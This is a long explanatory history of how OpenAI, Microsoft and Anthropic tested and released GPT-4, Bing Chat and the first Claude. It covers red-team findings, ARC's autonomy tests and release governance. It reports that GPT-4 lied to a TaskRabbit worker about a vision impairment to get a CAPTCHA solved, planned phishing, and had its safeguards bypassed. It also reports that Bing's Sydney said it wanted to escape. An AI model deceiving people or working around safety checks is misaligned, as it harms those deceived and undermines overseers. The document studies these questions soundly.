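The most detailed criticism from inside the programme came from Nathan Labenz, co-founder of Waymark, an AI video advertising company. Waymark had given OpenAI useful feedback as a customer, and by autumn 2022 Labenz was testing GPT-4 through a customer preview programme. He gave his account on his own podcast on 22 November 2023, five days after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and the 80,000 Hours podcast rebroadcast much of it. He said he had kept quiet until then because speaking earlier would have looked like an attack on the company.

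Labenz writes in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* that, late in the project, OpenAI gave the testers a version with "-safety" in its name and told them to expect it to refuse requests in all the unsafe categories. He asked it how to kill as many people as possible, and it did not refuse. He told OpenAI that he supported releasing GPT-4 because he thought the good would far outweigh the bad. He also told the company that it was nowhere near having the model under control, and that he had seen little in the project to suggest that OpenAI was on track.

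Labenz asked people he trusted what to do, and they advised him to contact OpenAI's board before going public. He spoke to one member and believed afterward that the board had not tried GPT-4 and didn't know how easily users could bypass its safeguards.

His account is a recollection from about a year later, given when people were looking for an explanation for Altman's dismissal. The host of 80,000 Hours warned listeners that nearly all the parties to that dispute denied it was about safety. Their denials are a reason to doubt that his experience explains the dismissal, but they have little bearing on whether a test version answered a question it should have refused.

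OpenAI's own examples partly support him. One prompt in the system card, very similar to his question, asks how to kill the most people with one dollar. GPT-4-early offered some hypothetical methods, but GPT-4-launch, the March version, declined. OpenAI picked the examples, so they don't show how reliably GPT-4-launch declined when people worded the question differently.

Many of the testers who spoke to Murgia were more positive and thought OpenAI's assessment was rigorous. Maarten Sap, who studies toxic language at Carnegie Mellon University, praised OpenAI's work on overt toxicity. Kahn and other security testers found the answers much safer by the end. Their views may differ from Labenz's partly because he described an unfinished model in 2022, while they were looking back after the release. Sap and Labenz also judged different things, with Sap considering how often the model said something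 vile and Labenz asking whether OpenAI could make it reliably obey a rule.

Even testers who thought well of the programme wanted more of it. Aviv Ovadya, a Harvard researcher on the red team, told Marketplace in *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, "red team" member says* that this kind of testing had to go further. Paul Röttger, the doctoral student who worked on hate speech, told Smith (2023) in *'The risk surface is massive'* that it was very hard to predict how people would use such models. Heather Frase of Georgetown University, who had tested whether GPT-4 could help criminals, told Murgia that things behave differently once they are in real use, so she proposed a public register of incidents like those for cyberattacks and consumer fraud.

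### What OpenAI wrote about red teaming in 2024

Lama Ahmad, who led the expert red teaming for GPT-4, published a paper with colleagues in 2024 on how OpenAI had come to organise outside testing. The paper also draws on several later models, so it is a better guide to what OpenAI had learned by 2024 than to what every tester experienced in 2022.

They recommended starting with questions such as who might be harmed and by whom, and basing the testers' instructions on the answers. When OpenAI wants to discover new risks, it often lets testers explore freely. When it already knows what it is looking for, it may specify the subjects, the kind of attacker to imagine and the format of the report. A tester with open instructions may find something that nobody at the company had thought of, but OpenAI then has to do more work to compare the findings.

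The paper also recommends that testers record their findings in a standard form. A report might include the prompt, the reply, the category of harm, a rating such as low, medium or high, and the reasons for the rating. For example, if a nurse and a toxicologist both got the model to suggest a dangerous dose of a common painkiller, the nurse might rate the answer high because patients ask about that drug every day, and the toxicologist might rate it low because the dose is easy to find online. The ratings alone would contradict each other, but from the reasons the company could see that the answer might hurt a patient who trusted it and would be of little help to a poisoner.

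Testers also need suitable access to the model. An API lets them send thousands of prompts from a program, and a chat window shows them what customers will see. A feedback platform can display several replies to one prompt side by side, which helps because the model can refuse a question once and answer it the next time.

Ahmad and colleagues divided access into four levels, based on how finished the model was. The last column of the table below compares these levels with what OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4.

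| Version | What testers can learn | Drawback | Who had it for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release, no safeguards | What the model can do at the outset | Hard to use, and unlike the product | Outside experts came close with GPT-4-early |
| Before release, some safeguards | Whether refusals and similar training work | Still unlike the product | Outside experts, with versions that led up to GPT-4-launch |
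| Before release, safeguards in the model and around it | Whether the safeguards hold together | May lack the monitoring and enforcement of the live service | OpenAI's staff, on 10 March 2023 |
| After release | How the whole service behaves | The public has it too | Everyone with access, from 14 March 2023 |

OpenAI's documents place the outside experts in the first two rows, which fits the company's aim of getting early warning while it could still retrain the model. It also means that nobody outside the company is on record as having checked the nearly finished product before its public release. Ahmad and colleagues listed independence among the benefits of external testing because it reduces real or perceived conflicts of interest. OpenAI had independent help in finding GPT-4's problems but relied on its own staff for the last check that it had dealt with them.

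Even outside testers are not fully independent. Ahmad and colleagues warned about "picking early winners", meaning that testers with businesses or research of their own get to see a new model before their rivals do. Labenz fitted that description because his company built its product with AI models and was an OpenAI customer. He had a reason to want good relations with OpenAI, which makes his criticism more believable and his support for the launch a little less so.

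They also discussed harm to the testers, who have to think like attackers and read disturbing material, and the risk that a tester's findings leak and show others how to do the same. They expected human testing to get harder as models improved, because judging a model's answer in an advanced subject requires knowing at least as much as the model. GPT-4 was still often vague or wrong in the subjects that worried OpenAI most, so in 2022 a good specialist could usually spot the mistakes.

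Ahmad and colleagues concluded that red teaming must be paired with thresholds set by people outside the company and a way to hold developers accountable for the risks that testers find. GPT-4's testers had neither; they could report dangerous answers, but OpenAI decided what to do about them.

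## What GPT-4's testers learned about dangerous capabilities

Most of OpenAI's automated tests measured how often GPT-4 gave a forbidden answer. A few outside specialists studied how much such an answer would help the user. They tested the model on weapons, computer security and chemistry, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) tested whether it could act on its own. OpenAI summarised the results in a few pages of the system card, with almost no numbers.

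### Weapons research with and without GPT-4

The testers studying nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons threats compared how long it took to research a set of questions with GPT-4 and with ordinary search engines. GPT-4 was faster, in some cases by several hours, and OpenAI reported no loss of accuracy in those cases. The information was already public but hard to find, and GPT-4 could collect and explain it in plain language. OpenAI thought this would mostly help people outside governments who had no scientific training.

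GPT-4's answers were often vague, impractical or wrong. Long answers contained more mistakes, and the model failed more often when testers asked for instructions with many steps. It repeated popular misconceptions about radioactivity, and the testers could not get it to design new biochemical substances.

GPT-4's mistakes often sounded convincing. A specialist would catch many of them, but a beginner would not, and OpenAI expected beginners to gain most. If the testers did the searching themselves, as OpenAI's account suggests, the time they saved is a poor guide to how far a beginner would get.

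The comparison with search engines made this test more informative than a collection of alarming answers. But OpenAI didn't publish the number of questions, the number of testers or the average time saved. It also didn't say whether the same person researched each question both ways. If so, the order could have affected the result, because people are likely to be quicker the second time they look something up.

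OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 alone was not enough for someone to obtain such a weapon, because an attacker would also need materials and laboratory equipment that are hard to get. This seems right, but it depends on facts about the world outside the model, which the testers had not examined. They also had not tried to estimate how likely anyone was to use the model in this way.

### Explaining flaws in code

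OpenAI also hired cybersecurity experts to test whether GPT-4 could find weaknesses in software and write programs that exploit them. GPT-4 could explain some weaknesses if the code was short enough to fit in its context window, the amount of text it could take in at once, but it was poor at building exploits. OpenAI judged it less effective than existing tools at finding previously unknown weaknesses.

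The experts also tested GPT-4 on social engineering, which means tricking people into giving away information or access. GPT-4 was bad at listing targets and at using recent facts about them, but it could draft realistic messages when a tester supplied the background. One tester used it to write targeted emails to a company's employees.

OpenAI illustrated the model's skill at reading code with an example in which GPT-4-launch listed five problems in one code sample, including a weak method of storing passwords. One sample can't show how often the model misses a flaw or reports one that isn't there.

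The finding about short code may also have been out of date by the time GPT-4 was released. OpenAI said the final version had a longer context than the versions ARC tested, but didn't say which version the cybersecurity experts tested. If they had an early one, the released model could probably handle larger programs than they reported.

### A chemist with tools

The chemist who connected GPT-4 to outside tools was testing the combined system. The model wrote its next step, named a tool and gave the input for it. A program ran the tool and added the result to the text, and the model continued from there. In the run that OpenAI published, GPT-4-early was looking for compounds similar to the leukaemia drug. It sent a compound's name to a tool that needed the molecule written in a special notation, got an error, and used another tool to look up the notation.

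The tester also tried to buy one of the compounds that the system proposed. The supplier insisted on a university or laboratory address, but the package arrived at the tester's home. OpenAI couldn't tell whether the supplier had made a mistake or knew that the tester worked at a university.

OpenAI said that someone could use the same approach to find alternatives to dangerous compounds. That is plausible, but the published run involved only a harmless drug. A synthesis planner, another of the tools, suggested the changes to the molecules. A chemist with the same tools and no language model might have done as well, but OpenAI didn't report that comparison. Still, the demonstration was good evidence that testing a model by itself can underestimate what people will do with it once they connect it to other software.

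### ARC's test of autonomy

ARC wanted to know what GPT-4 could do with very little human help. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, led the test. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, an interview published in June 2023, she said ARC's threshold for concern was whether a model could plausibly copy itself to other machines and keep itself running if nobody tried to stop it. She argued that most technologies do limited damage because a person has to decide to use them, and that this limit is much weaker for a system that can operate alone.

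ARC connected GPT-4 to a program that let it run code, reason in steps and delegate work to copies of itself. The researchers wanted to know whether this program, running on a rented server with a small amount of money, could earn more, set up copies of itself and become harder to shut down. They broke the problem into smaller tasks, such as installing an open-source language model on a new server, hiring people online for small jobs and phishing, which means using a deceptive message to get someone's login details.

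ARC's researchers gave GPT-4 a lot of help so they could estimate how well a better-equipped version might do. They had no good way to connect it to the web, so a person made the clicks it specified and described the page to it. Sometimes the model produced several possible next steps and a person picked the best one. People also corrected some kinds of mistakes, such as invented facts, to see whether GPT-4 would then succeed or had a deeper reasoning problem.

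Even with this help, GPT-4 was ineffective at copying itself and gathering resources. OpenAI wrote that the model was "probably not yet capable" of doing so on its own. Barnes described a typical weakness, in which GPT-4 could write a fairly detailed plan for a phishing campaign but would send the email before building the website it linked to.

One episode got much more attention than the overall result. GPT-4 contacted a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs site, to get a CAPTCHA solved (a puzzle websites use to block automated programs). The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4, which had instructions to reason out loud, wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should invent an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. Vice's *GPT-4 Hired Unwitting TaskRabbit Worker By Pretending to Be ‘Vision-Impaired’ Human* reported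 that GPT-4 had tricked a real person, and said some details were unclear because OpenAI had published only a broad outline of the experiment.

The episode is good evidence that GPT-4 could tell a useful lie during a task. It is weaker evidence of how often the model would do so, because OpenAI described one case and gave no count of others. A person did the browsing, so the episode doesn't show that GPT-4 could have hired the worker unaided.

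### Why OpenAI called for another test

ARC had only early versions of GPT-4 and could not fine-tune them. In the system card, published the day GPT-4 was released, OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge GPT-4-launch.

ARC needed the final version partly because of its longer context, since a model with a short context loses track of a long task.

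Fine-tuning mattered because a model may fail for reasons that a little training could remove. It may refuse a task, claim that it can't do something it can do, or keep making the same small mistake. Small mistakes can ruin long tasks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a task has 100 steps, any uncorrected mistake ruins it, and a model gets each step right 95 per cent of the time. The model will finish fewer than 1 attempt in 100. If training raises its success rate on each step to 99 per cent, it will finish about 37 in 100. A tester who saw only the untuned model would reasonably report that it couldn't do the task, and might not realise how close it was to succeeding.

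ARC's manual corrections were a substitute for fine-tuning. The researchers tried to guess which problems fine-tuning would remove and fixed those themselves. The method depended on correct guesses, although Barnes said that by June 2023 they had not found ways to make the models much better at these tasks.

ARC's evaluation team, which had become METR, later objected to people calling this work an audit. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes the tests of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude as informal pilots or research collaborations. The team worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had no right to share its findings outside the laboratories. It lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation, and there was no formal expectation that its results would inform release decisions.

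OpenAI later gave outsiders access to versions closer to the final product. According to its *GPT-4o System Card*, 65 red teamers tested final candidates for GPT-4o, which it released in 2024.

### The same model after release

Barnes's team tested GPT-4 again after its release. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of four agents, each a language model combined with a program that let it act. Two used the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released on 14 March, one used a pre-release version, and one used Claude. The researchers gave the agents twelve tasks, ranging from finding a password in a set of files to carrying out a phishing attack on a student who had agreed to take part. They thought any system able to survive and copy itself in the real world could do most or all of these tasks.

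The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In the phishing attempt, GPT-4 took more than a hundred actions and researched the wrong person, who had the same name as the target student. Ten of its actions, or about 6 per cent, were refusals, and each time a researcher replaced the refusal with a sentence agreeing to continue. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the agents were far from able to replicate and adapt on their own.

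The team now had the released version, which met one of OpenAI's two conditions, but it still had not fine-tuned the model. The researchers wrote that their tests did not establish an upper limit on the risk, because someone could fine-tune a model or build better software around it. They also made only 48 runs, one for each agent on each task, and set the models to give their most likely answer every time, so the results give little evidence of how much performance varies.

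*ARC Evals new report*, an announcement of the study, concludes that casual users who could not fine-tune GPT-4 were highly unlikely to get near the threshold, but that a laboratory could significantly raise a model's abilities in this area by fine-tuning it for an unrelated purpose. A company could therefore test a model, find nothing, and then make the result obsolete through ordinary product work.

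### Measuring uplift against a control group

To learn whether a model makes people more dangerous, researchers need a baseline, which is what the same people could do without it. They usually measure this with a control group that does the same tasks under the same conditions but without the model. Assigning people to groups at random should roughly balance out differences in skill. The weapons testers used search engines as a baseline, but OpenAI did not report whether it assigned people to groups.

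*Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a controlled test that OpenAI ran ten months after GPT-4's release. The participants were 50 biology experts with doctorates and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use only the internet, while the other half also had GPT-4. Each person did five written research tasks, one for each stage from choosing a biological agent to releasing it. Specialists marked the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used the model.

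Access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points among experts and 0.25 among students. Neither difference was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for making multiple comparisons. Without a correction, a researcher who makes 20 comparisons, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, should expect about one false alarm. But the correction also makes real effects harder to detect. OpenAI noted that the result would have been significant if it had looked only at total accuracy.

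The study had only about 25 people in each of the four groups, so it could detect only very large effects. The experts also had a special version of the model that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students had the ordinary one and spent some of their time trying to get around its safeguards. This difference may partly explain the larger gain among experts.

In 2024, OpenAI found no evidence that GPT-4 saved time, whereas the system card had reported savings of hours. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the 2024 tasks took only 20 to 30 minutes each on average and the participants had different questions. But the earlier figure was the most concrete evidence of danger in OpenAI's weapons tests, and the company did not reproduce it when it used a control group.

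Building a working weapon also takes more than accurate written answers. Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought that both OpenAI and RAND, a research organisation, might have overstated their conclusions. RAND concluded that language models did not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor, but it tested only whether people could produce a plan.

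### From written answers to the laboratory

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in an equipped laboratory in the summer of 2025. The tasks together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants got safety training and a goal for each task, but no protocols, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with the safety classifiers off.

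The main outcome, registered before the trial, was how many people finished the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent).

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real difference. Even if ten people in the AI group had succeeded, twice as many as in the control group, the result would not have been significant on the test the researchers used. They later combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through most of the procedures. AI seems likely to have given a modest benefit, but not a very large one.

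In one of the core tasks, growing cells, 68.8 per cent of participants with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet control group. Both groups said YouTube was the most helpful resource. Without the control group, the AI group's result would look like alarming evidence that chatbots can teach beginners to do laboratory work.

The participants' opinions would have been an equally poor guide. Over the eight weeks, people without AI grew more convinced that it would have helped them, while people with it grew less convinced that it was helping. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, although such models had outperformed experts on written biology tests.

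The models in this trial were about two years newer than GPT-4. If they gave beginners only modest help in the laboratory, GPT-4 probably would have given them no more, which supports OpenAI's 2023 view that information was not the main obstacle. The trial is weaker evidence about trained biologists, or about models released since 2025.

### Deciding in advance what would be too much

A control group shows how much difference a model makes, but the company still has to decide how large a difference is unacceptable. Setting this threshold before the test helps because the people choosing it don't yet know the result or how much a delay would cost.

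In its 2024 study, OpenAI treated a score of 8 out of 10 as a level of increased concern and counted how many people reached it. On almost all the questions, more people reached it with GPT-4 than without, but the differences were not statistically significant. OpenAI said it didn't know how large an increase in access to information would be dangerous. It also questioned the usual statistical standard, which is designed to avoid false alarms, because missing a real danger could be much worse.

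When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, a threshold affected its decision even though the result was uncertain. Anthropic's policy required stronger protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons such as pandemic agents. Ho and Berg's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* describes how the company turned on these protections because it could no longer clearly rule out this capability, though it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold.

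OpenAI published no comparable rule for GPT-4. If it had decided beforehand that saving a weapons researcher several hours was too much help, the testers' finding would have required some action. Without a rule, OpenAI could accept the finding, train the model to refuse more of these requests and release it.

### What a negative result could mean in March 2023

In March 2023, testers' failure to find a dangerous capability in GPT-4 did not show that the model lacked it, because they had limited time and used particular versions and tools. "No dangerous capability found" would also be a misleading summary of the weapons tests, since the testers found that GPT-4 could help with some of the research.

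The case for ARC's negative result was stronger than its limited access suggests. GPT-4 fell well short of the threshold, failing at tasks much easier than surviving on its own even when people corrected its mistakes. Later tests of the released version gave a similar result. A small improvement in training or tools is less likely to close a large gap. But OpenAI did not publish a measure of that gap in March 2023, so readers of the system card had to rely on the judgement of ARC's team.

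The result could also become outdated quickly. When ARC tested GPT-4, a person had to browse the web for it. By June, OpenAI's plug-ins could do this, as Barnes pointed out. A model can become more useful to an attacker after release, even if its weights stay the same, because other people build tools for it.

Companies later ran many more tests but did not always explain what the results meant. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticises OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for publishing results that often look strong, especially on biological and cyber threats, without explaining why they indicate that a model is safe. In 2023 OpenAI was fairly candid about this problem with ARC's tests, saying what evidence was missing, but it released GPT-4 without waiting for that evidence.

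## Who could delay a release

OpenAI's testers reported on GPT-4 for about seven months, but the model's credits don't show who decided whether their findings were a reason to delay the release. OpenAI listed Sandhini Agarwal as launch safety lead and Bianca Martin as release program management lead, but didn't explain whether either could change the release date. The credits have headings for hardware correctness and pricing, but none for approving the release.

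### A forecast that favoured waiting

OpenAI worried that releasing GPT-4 would push its rivals to hurry, lower their safety standards and copy bad practices, a danger it called "acceleration risk". To estimate this risk, it recruited people with good records in forecasting competitions to predict how changes to the timing, publicity or commercial terms of the release would affect concrete signs of racing.

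A forecaster can answer this kind of question by making the same prediction under two assumptions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she gives a rival a 60 per cent chance of releasing a comparable model by the end of the year if GPT-4 comes out in March, and a 45 per cent chance if it comes out in September. She then estimates that the delay would lower the chance by 15 percentage points. OpenAI did not publish its questions, the number of forecasters or any of their probabilities.

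OpenAI did publish the direction of two results in the system card. The forecasters predicted that delaying GPT-4 by a further six months would reduce acceleration, and so would announcing it more quietly than GPT-3. OpenAI released the model in March anyway, with a launch post and a long technical report. It wrote that recent releases, probably meaning ChatGPT, had shown the limits of a quiet announcement when the public could easily try a new capability.

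OpenAI didn't explain why it rejected the delay, though there are reasonable grounds for rejecting it. The forecast covered only racing, so it left out any good GPT-4 might do in those six months, and OpenAI described the method as experimental. The company also gave the danger of racing as one reason for the months it had already spent on safety work, so it could argue that it had already waited. Anthropic had also held back its assistant, Claude, partly because it feared speeding up a race.

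OpenAI's Charter promised that the company would stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start helping it if the rival came close to building artificial general intelligence first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the rival succeeding within two years. No comparable commitment governed ordinary releases, so OpenAI could follow or ignore the forecast.

### GPT-4 in Bing

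Some members of the public were using GPT-4 before OpenAI announced it, through a chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Microsoft, OpenAI's investor and partner, opened a preview of the chatbot to a limited number of people in February 2023. The chatbot told Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine, that it loved him, and that he was not happily married. The newspaper put the exchange on its front page, and Microsoft and OpenAI rushed to reassure people, according to Fortune (2023).

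Bing Chat's problems came mostly in long conversations, so Microsoft limited users to five messages per chat and 50 per day (IBTimes UK, *Microsoft ignored OpenAI's warning about launching unfinished Bing Chat service*). By 22 February it was extending the chatbot to phones (Associated Press in Fortune, *Despite strange A.I. behavior and major fixes*, 2023).

In a submission to the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) wrote that it had worked with OpenAI to red-team the model underlying its chatbot. A multidisciplinary Microsoft team then did many rounds of red teaming on the chatbot itself before the preview. Other testers used it as ordinary people would, to look for unintended harm. The company built new measurements for jailbreaks, harmful content and answers unsupported by a source, and added filters and written instructions to guide the model. It did not say how many staff or hours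 this took.

None of this prevented the chatbot's behavior as Sydney. A plausible explanation is that the testers rarely talked to it for as long as Roose did. Microsoft's submission lists a limit on conversation length among its safeguards, but the company set the limit of five messages only after the first week of public use. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, defended learning this way, telling Axios that month, "You have to get it out and test it with people," as quoted in the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*.

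A small preview exposes fewer people to faults that a laboratory would miss, but OpenAI seems to have expected the faults in Bing. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had warned Microsoft to move slowly because reducing the inaccurate and strange answers could take time. *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* (Lokmat Times, 2023) summarizes that report. If the report is right, the company that knew the model best advised caution but could not, or did not, insist on it.

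When OpenAI's staff tested GPT-4-launch on 10 March, users of the Bing preview had been talking to a related version for weeks. OpenAI could still have postponed its own product, but not the public's first contact with the model. In its acknowledgements, OpenAI thanked the Bing team and Microsoft's safety teams for their "partnership on safe deployment".

### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI (2023) described in its October submission to the UK summit. The board had to approve any decision by either company to deploy a model above a certain capability threshold. It dealt only with deployment, so it had no say over whether to train a model.

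According to Microsoft, it and OpenAI agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review by their joint Deployment Safety Board before a model's first release or its later use in a product. Staff then prepared documents on how they had identified, measured and managed the risks, including any adversarial testing and outside evaluations. After the board's review, Microsoft separately reviewed the finished product and could add further safeguards and measure their effect.

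On paper, the board was the strongest check on GPT-4, since either company could presumably have used it to stop the other. But neither submission names the board's members, gives the threshold, or explains what happened when the two sides disagreed. The companies also published no minutes or conclusions from the board's review of GPT-4, so outsiders can't tell whether it asked for changes.

It is unclear when the board was formed. Microsoft dated its processes to 2021, and OpenAI called GPT-4 the first deployment eligible for review. In 2024, however, a Microsoft spokesman said that "a predecessor" of the board had approved the first GPT-4 technology, in early 2023. The process may have existed before the board had its final name or form. A gap in the process came to light because of a test in India.

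### The test in India

Microsoft told Semafor in February 2023 that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, using "earlier models". Al-Sibai reported in *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago* that the chatbot was already misbehaving there by late November 2022. OpenAI's outside experts were still testing GPT-4 at that point.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, gave Roose (2024) a different account of which model Microsoft had used. OpenAI had credited him as one of four people who worked on the acceleration forecasts. Microsoft changed its position after Roose's article appeared.

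| Claim | Basis | Microsoft's response |
|---|---|---|
| Bing users in India received answers from an early GPT-4 in 2022 | Kokotajlo, describing what some colleagues believed | Denied, then confirmed |
| The Deployment Safety Board had not approved the test beforehand | Kokotajlo, from what others had told him | Confirmed, adding that approval came later |
| The board learned that Bing was acting strangely and did nothing to stop a wider release | Kokotajlo | Not addressed in the second statement |

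Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, first told Roose that the tests in India had used no OpenAI models. After publication, he said that further research had found a "small flight", meaning a trial release to some users, which "mixed in results from an early version" of GPT-4.

Kokotajlo's account was second-hand, and he was campaigning for stricter rules on AI companies. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, written while Microsoft still denied the claim, pointed out that it was his only specific complaint in the article. But he had refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although he stood to lose about $1.7 million in equity. More importantly, Microsoft later confirmed the parts of his account it could check in its own records.

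Microsoft's confirmation did not include the number of participants. The trial mixed answers from GPT-4 with others, so the strange replies may have come from an older model. Kokotajlo is still the only source for the claim that the safety board let the wider release go ahead regardless. But the missing review is a documented failure of the one procedure that both companies had agreed to follow, and approval given after a test has run can't delay it.

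In April 2026, a *New Yorker* investigation alleged that OpenAI had advised against the GPT-4 test in India and that Microsoft had gone ahead without clearance. The magazine drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. The allegation would fit the *Wall Street Journal*'s account of the Bing launch, in which Microsoft also ignored OpenAI's advice. If true, it would also mean that OpenAI knew about a test that should have gone to the board, which would make it harder to blame Microsoft alone.

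### What OpenAI's directors knew

OpenAI's board of directors, which was separate from the Deployment Safety Board, controlled the company through its non-profit parent. The board could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but nothing on record shows that it had to approve a new model. It had to rely on the executives for information.

The directors came to distrust what they were told about safety. When they dismissed Altman in November 2023, they said only that he had not been consistently candid with them. Later reporting, collected in *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026), included allegations that he had withheld information about the timing of ChatGPT's launch and had given the board "inaccurate information about the small number of formal safety processes" at the company.

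The test in India was one of the red flags that led to Altman's dismissal, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. Windows Central reported that Altman had attended a board meeting without mentioning the test, though OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations. If that report is accurate, the directors hadn't heard about the test and so could hardly have objected to it.

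During Elon Musk's 2026 lawsuit against Altman, OpenAI and Microsoft, Musk's lawyers used testimony from former insiders to attack Altman's credibility. *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (Axios, 2026) reports that these insiders included the former director Helen Toner and the former chief technology officer Mira Murati. Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board, and that he had not been telling the truth.

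*Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported this testimony but did not name the model, so the episode may have come after GPT-4's release. Murati was under oath, but she now runs a competing AI company, as does Musk. The jury rejected Musk's case in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case was about OpenAI's change into a for-profit business, and the jury did not have to decide who had approved which model.

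The directors' main power, dismissing the chief executive, also proved hard to use. Within days of Altman's dismissal, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to resign, and Microsoft's chief executive had offered to hire them all. Altman returned on 22 November with a new board. If the directors had wanted to delay GPT-4 that March, they would have faced the same problem, because dismissing the chief executive, or threatening to, was their only clear way to force a delay.

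### Was the release properly decided?

There is a good case that OpenAI was careful in releasing GPT-4. It spent more than six months testing and retraining the model before announcing it, and published unflattering examples along with a forecast that weighed against its decision to release. Microsoft first opened the new Bing to a limited group. Most of the OpenAI testers who spoke to Sherwood News thought the company took safety seriously and had a robust process. Nathan Labenz, the tester who took his worries to a board member, supported the release.

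Giving each tester a veto would have been odd. A chemist who had spent 20 hours with an early version knew a lot about its chemistry but very little about how useful it was to students or programmers. Someone had to weigh the testers' findings against each other, and the executives were the obvious choice.

None of the testers could overrule the developers. In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI recommended that developers require assurance of sufficient safety above a "safety critical threshold", but it did not say whether GPT-4 was above one.

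Staff who disagreed also had few options. Kokotajlo said he urged Altman in 2023 to "pivot to safety", and that Altman claimed to agree but little changed. He and other former employees later complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies responsible.

If the staff's final test on 10 March had found something terrible, Altman and his colleagues would probably have postponed the launch, if only to protect the company's reputation. For findings that were worrying but arguable, such as the hours that GPT-4 saved people researching weapons or the forecast about racing, a delay depended on how the executives weighed them. Tong reported in *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* that a later safety plan left release decisions to OpenAI's executives but allowed the directors to reverse them.

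## Anthropic from the first Claude to July 2023

By the time OpenAI released GPT-4, despite a forecast that favoured waiting, Anthropic had kept its own assistant, Claude, off the market for most of a year. Anthropic was younger and much smaller than OpenAI. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had led the teams behind GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, had overseen OpenAI's policy and safety teams, according to the payments news site PYMNTS.

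### A company of about 160 people

Anthropic had around 160 employees in mid-2023, according to a *New York Times* figure cited by PYMNTS. It probably had fewer in March, because it was growing quickly, and TIME's *Inside Anthropic* put the staff at around 500 the following year. OpenAI credited 75 people with testing GPT-4 for harm or watching for misuse, equal to nearly half of Anthropic's mid-2023 staff. TIME called Anthropic the smallest and least well financed of the companies building frontier models, though it had raised more than $1 billion, about half of it from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which later failed.

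Anthropic has described its safety work by team and subject, without saying how many people did it. An undated Anthropic page, *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, names six teams: Alignment, Assurance, Interpretability, Security, Societal Impacts, and Trust & Safety. Anthropic wrote the page after July 2023, so some of these teams may not have existed when Claude was released.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), an essay published on 8 March, six days before the release, is a better guide to early 2023. It lists six areas of safety research, most of them about how to train or understand models in general. Two are close to evaluation. In the first, researchers wanted to deliberately train traits such as deception into small models, to study them before a more capable model developed them by itself. They ruled out doing this with models able to do serious harm. The second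 was the effect of models on society, which included the 2022 crowdworker study. The essay doesn't describe a routine set of tests that a model had to go through before Anthropic sold it.

Anthropic also hired contractors. At a Senate hearing in July 2023, a senator asked Amodei about the Kenyan workers who had screened disturbing text for OpenAI. He replied that more than 75 per cent of the workers at Anthropic's contracting firms were from the United States and Canada, and that all earned more than California's minimum wage. He added that he would have to check the exact numbers (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024).

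From 2022, before customers had access to Claude, Anthropic let selected outside researchers use it to study safety and effects on society. Anthropic doesn't say how many there were, which versions they used or what they could publish, so they are hard to compare with the 41 outside experts OpenAI named. ARC also tested Claude, in the same informal way as it tested GPT-4.

### The first Claude

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. It wrote in March 2023 that it had decided to put safety research on the model ahead of a public release. By 8 March 2023 it had begun to deploy Claude because, it said, the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. On 14 March, the day GPT-4 was released, Anthropic released Claude and a second model, Claude Instant, through a chat page and an API, according to Willison.

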